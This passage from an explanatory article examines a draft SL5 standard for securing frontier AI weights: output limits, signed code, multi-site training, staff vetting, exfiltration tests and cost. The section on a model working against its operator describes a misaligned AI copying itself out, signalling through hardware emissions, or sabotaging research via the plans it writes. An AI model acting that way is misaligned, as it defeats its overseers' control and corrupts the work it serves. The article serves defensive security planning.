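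If the researcher has a new question after seeing the table, they have to submit another program. For code that controls access to the weights, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it. If the same delay applied here, twenty attempts in a row, which a researcher today might make in an afternoon, would take almost three weeks.

To publish the table, someone would also have to move it out of the SL5 network, which has no outside connection. The draft's detailed screening rules cover incoming data, so a laboratory would need its own rules for releasing results, perhaps with two checkers and a record of earlier releases, as in a research data centre.

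Thiergart and colleagues require tamper-evident records of the checks on the chips, but they don't assign a route for logs to leave an enclave. The 137-megabyte limit would easily accommodate 0.6 megabytes of daily totals, but a 50-byte record for each of a million internal requests would use more than a third of it. Full logs would have to stay inside the enclave.

At SL4, RAND suggests sending monitoring logs through a data diode to a separate isolated network. If an operator did this with an enclave, either the diode's traffic would have to count towards the limit, or the log store would need the same protection as the weights.

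### Why the design doesn't suit a consumer product

The SL5 network contains no publicly accessible systems, so customers can't send requests to a model inside it. Relaxing that rule wouldn't help much, because a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day sends about 7,300 times the daily limit of 137 megabytes. Shortening and compressing its answers 29-fold, the best practical result in the compression experiments, would still leave it sending about 250 times the limit.

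The limit is less of a problem for the company's own employees. It allows about 68,000 answers of 500 tokens each day, or 68 for each of 1,000 employees, if agents and logs don't use any of the same allowance.

A company could keep its newest model in an enclave for research and sell access to a weaker one outside. If it later wanted to sell access to the newest model too, it would have to move those weights out of the SL5 network and accept lower protection for them. The sealed device that RAND proposed was meant to avoid this choice by serving the public without exposing the weights. Until somebody builds one, a company has to decide for each model whether the income from selling access justifies the lower protection.

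### Training across several sites

Large training runs may need more electricity than one site can supply, so companies have reason to spread them over several sites. The chips then have to exchange updates to the weights, usually every few seconds. An update to a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes, which is far above any limit on outgoing data that would protect the model.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make such training infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. In a 90-day run, each site would receive about 90 updates from the others. It is unclear how well a model would learn this way, and someone would have to guard the sensitive data in transit every day.

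The draft could allow fast encrypted links between enclaves instead, but its designers aren't sure that even several encryption devices in a row would keep out a state attacker over a long distance. They ask for evidence on this and say it could change the requirement.

### Harmless operations that leak when combined

Signing every program doesn't guarantee that the programs are safe together. RAND gives the example of code that reads out a single weight. One weight reveals almost nothing, but anyone who can run the code repeatedly can collect the whole model.

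The same thing can happen on an AI chip, where a task consists of many small operations. Each may have a valid signature, but a compromised computer could call them in an unintended order. Thiergart and colleagues note that current chips can't prevent this, and they consider two remedies promising. The chip could check that operations arrive in an approved sequence, or programmers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these don't leak data, separately or in combination. The second method doesn't depend on chip makers, but it may make the software more complicated. It isn't clear whether either method works for all the tasks an enclave has to run.

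The outgoing limit still applies if both methods fail. An intruder who got the chips to release the weights could send them out at no more than 1.6 kilobytes per second.

### Staff and the limits of private vetting

The limit on the cable doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. They fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, go through interviews, and have their background checked again every 13 months.

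A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a security clearance, but doubt that it is sufficient against the attacker they describe. Government help might require classified contracts or new laws. Privacy rules in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

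The company's own security chief also certifies that a facility meets the standard. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A chief whose employer has spent billions on a building would be under some pressure to approve it.

### A model that works against its operator

The standard counts a misaligned model, one with aims its operator doesn't share, as a distinct kind of insider that might copy itself out or sabotage research. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to this threat. Its designers point out that many of the defences against state attackers would also help, and they expect later versions to address the threat more directly.

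The limit on outgoing data works the same way regardless of who or what sends it. The rule on approved code also prevents a model from writing a program that reads its own weights and running it in the enclave without review. The draft requires shielded racks around the systems that handle protected models, partly because an advanced model might vary the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware to send messages. The racks must weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

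Sabotage, by contrast, needs very little bandwidth, because a bad instruction fits in one sentence. If a model in the enclave writes plans that other models carry out, it can influence everything outside through those plans, which are a permitted channel. The confined machines limit the immediate damage, but somebody still has to notice if the research itself is subtly wrong.

### Checking that the isolation is real

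An operator can wrongly believe that a network is isolated, for example because someone left a cable connected or misconfigured a filter. RAND lists incorrect configuration among the ways to steal weights, and from SL4 upwards it rules out relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most for security. A test environment that reaches the internet through a software filter would fail that requirement, even if the filter's rules were carefully written.

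RAND also recommends that operators test their own boundary by attacking it. A program inside the protected environment would continually try to copy itself and contact an internet address. If a message reached that address, the operator would learn of a gap, ideally before an intruder found it. A team would also search by hand for less obvious ways out.

NIST's text for SC-7(10) already requires exfiltration tests, but the draft standard doesn't say how often to run them. Running an automated test continuously seems reasonable for a network that should have no way out, since it takes few resources. But the test can find only the kinds of exit that its programmers thought to try.

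### Cost, delay and disagreement

Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the US government to own them and run them in partnership with companies. Small pilot sites would come first, and would run finished models but not train new ones. Nevo thinks the US is still years away from being able to protect its AI systems against other states, even if its security depended on it.

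Nevo argues that companies are unlikely to pay for all this voluntarily. They would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind rivals that didn't.

Chips are another source of delay, because their makers have to include the security features before production starts, and designing them takes years. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of the draft's requirements because they rely on the computer's main processor to protect their memory. Commercial chip makers also don't usually plan for an attacker who can take the chip apart.

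People who would have to follow the standard have given input on the draft. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being listed doesn't mean endorsing the whole document.

Practitioners were already divided when RAND interviewed them. Some called output limits an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and do that work great harm. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others considered this unnecessary or impossible. Opinions on the top security levels differed even more. A few experts believed that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The draft's low output limits and slow code reviews are the kind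 of measure that divided practitioners most, and no one has published results from a working enclave that could settle the disagreement.

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Laboratories would have to finish much of the preparation before that decision. The same page warns that SL5 will probably arrive too late without a change of course, only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, which is when the draft's designers think laboratories will need it most.
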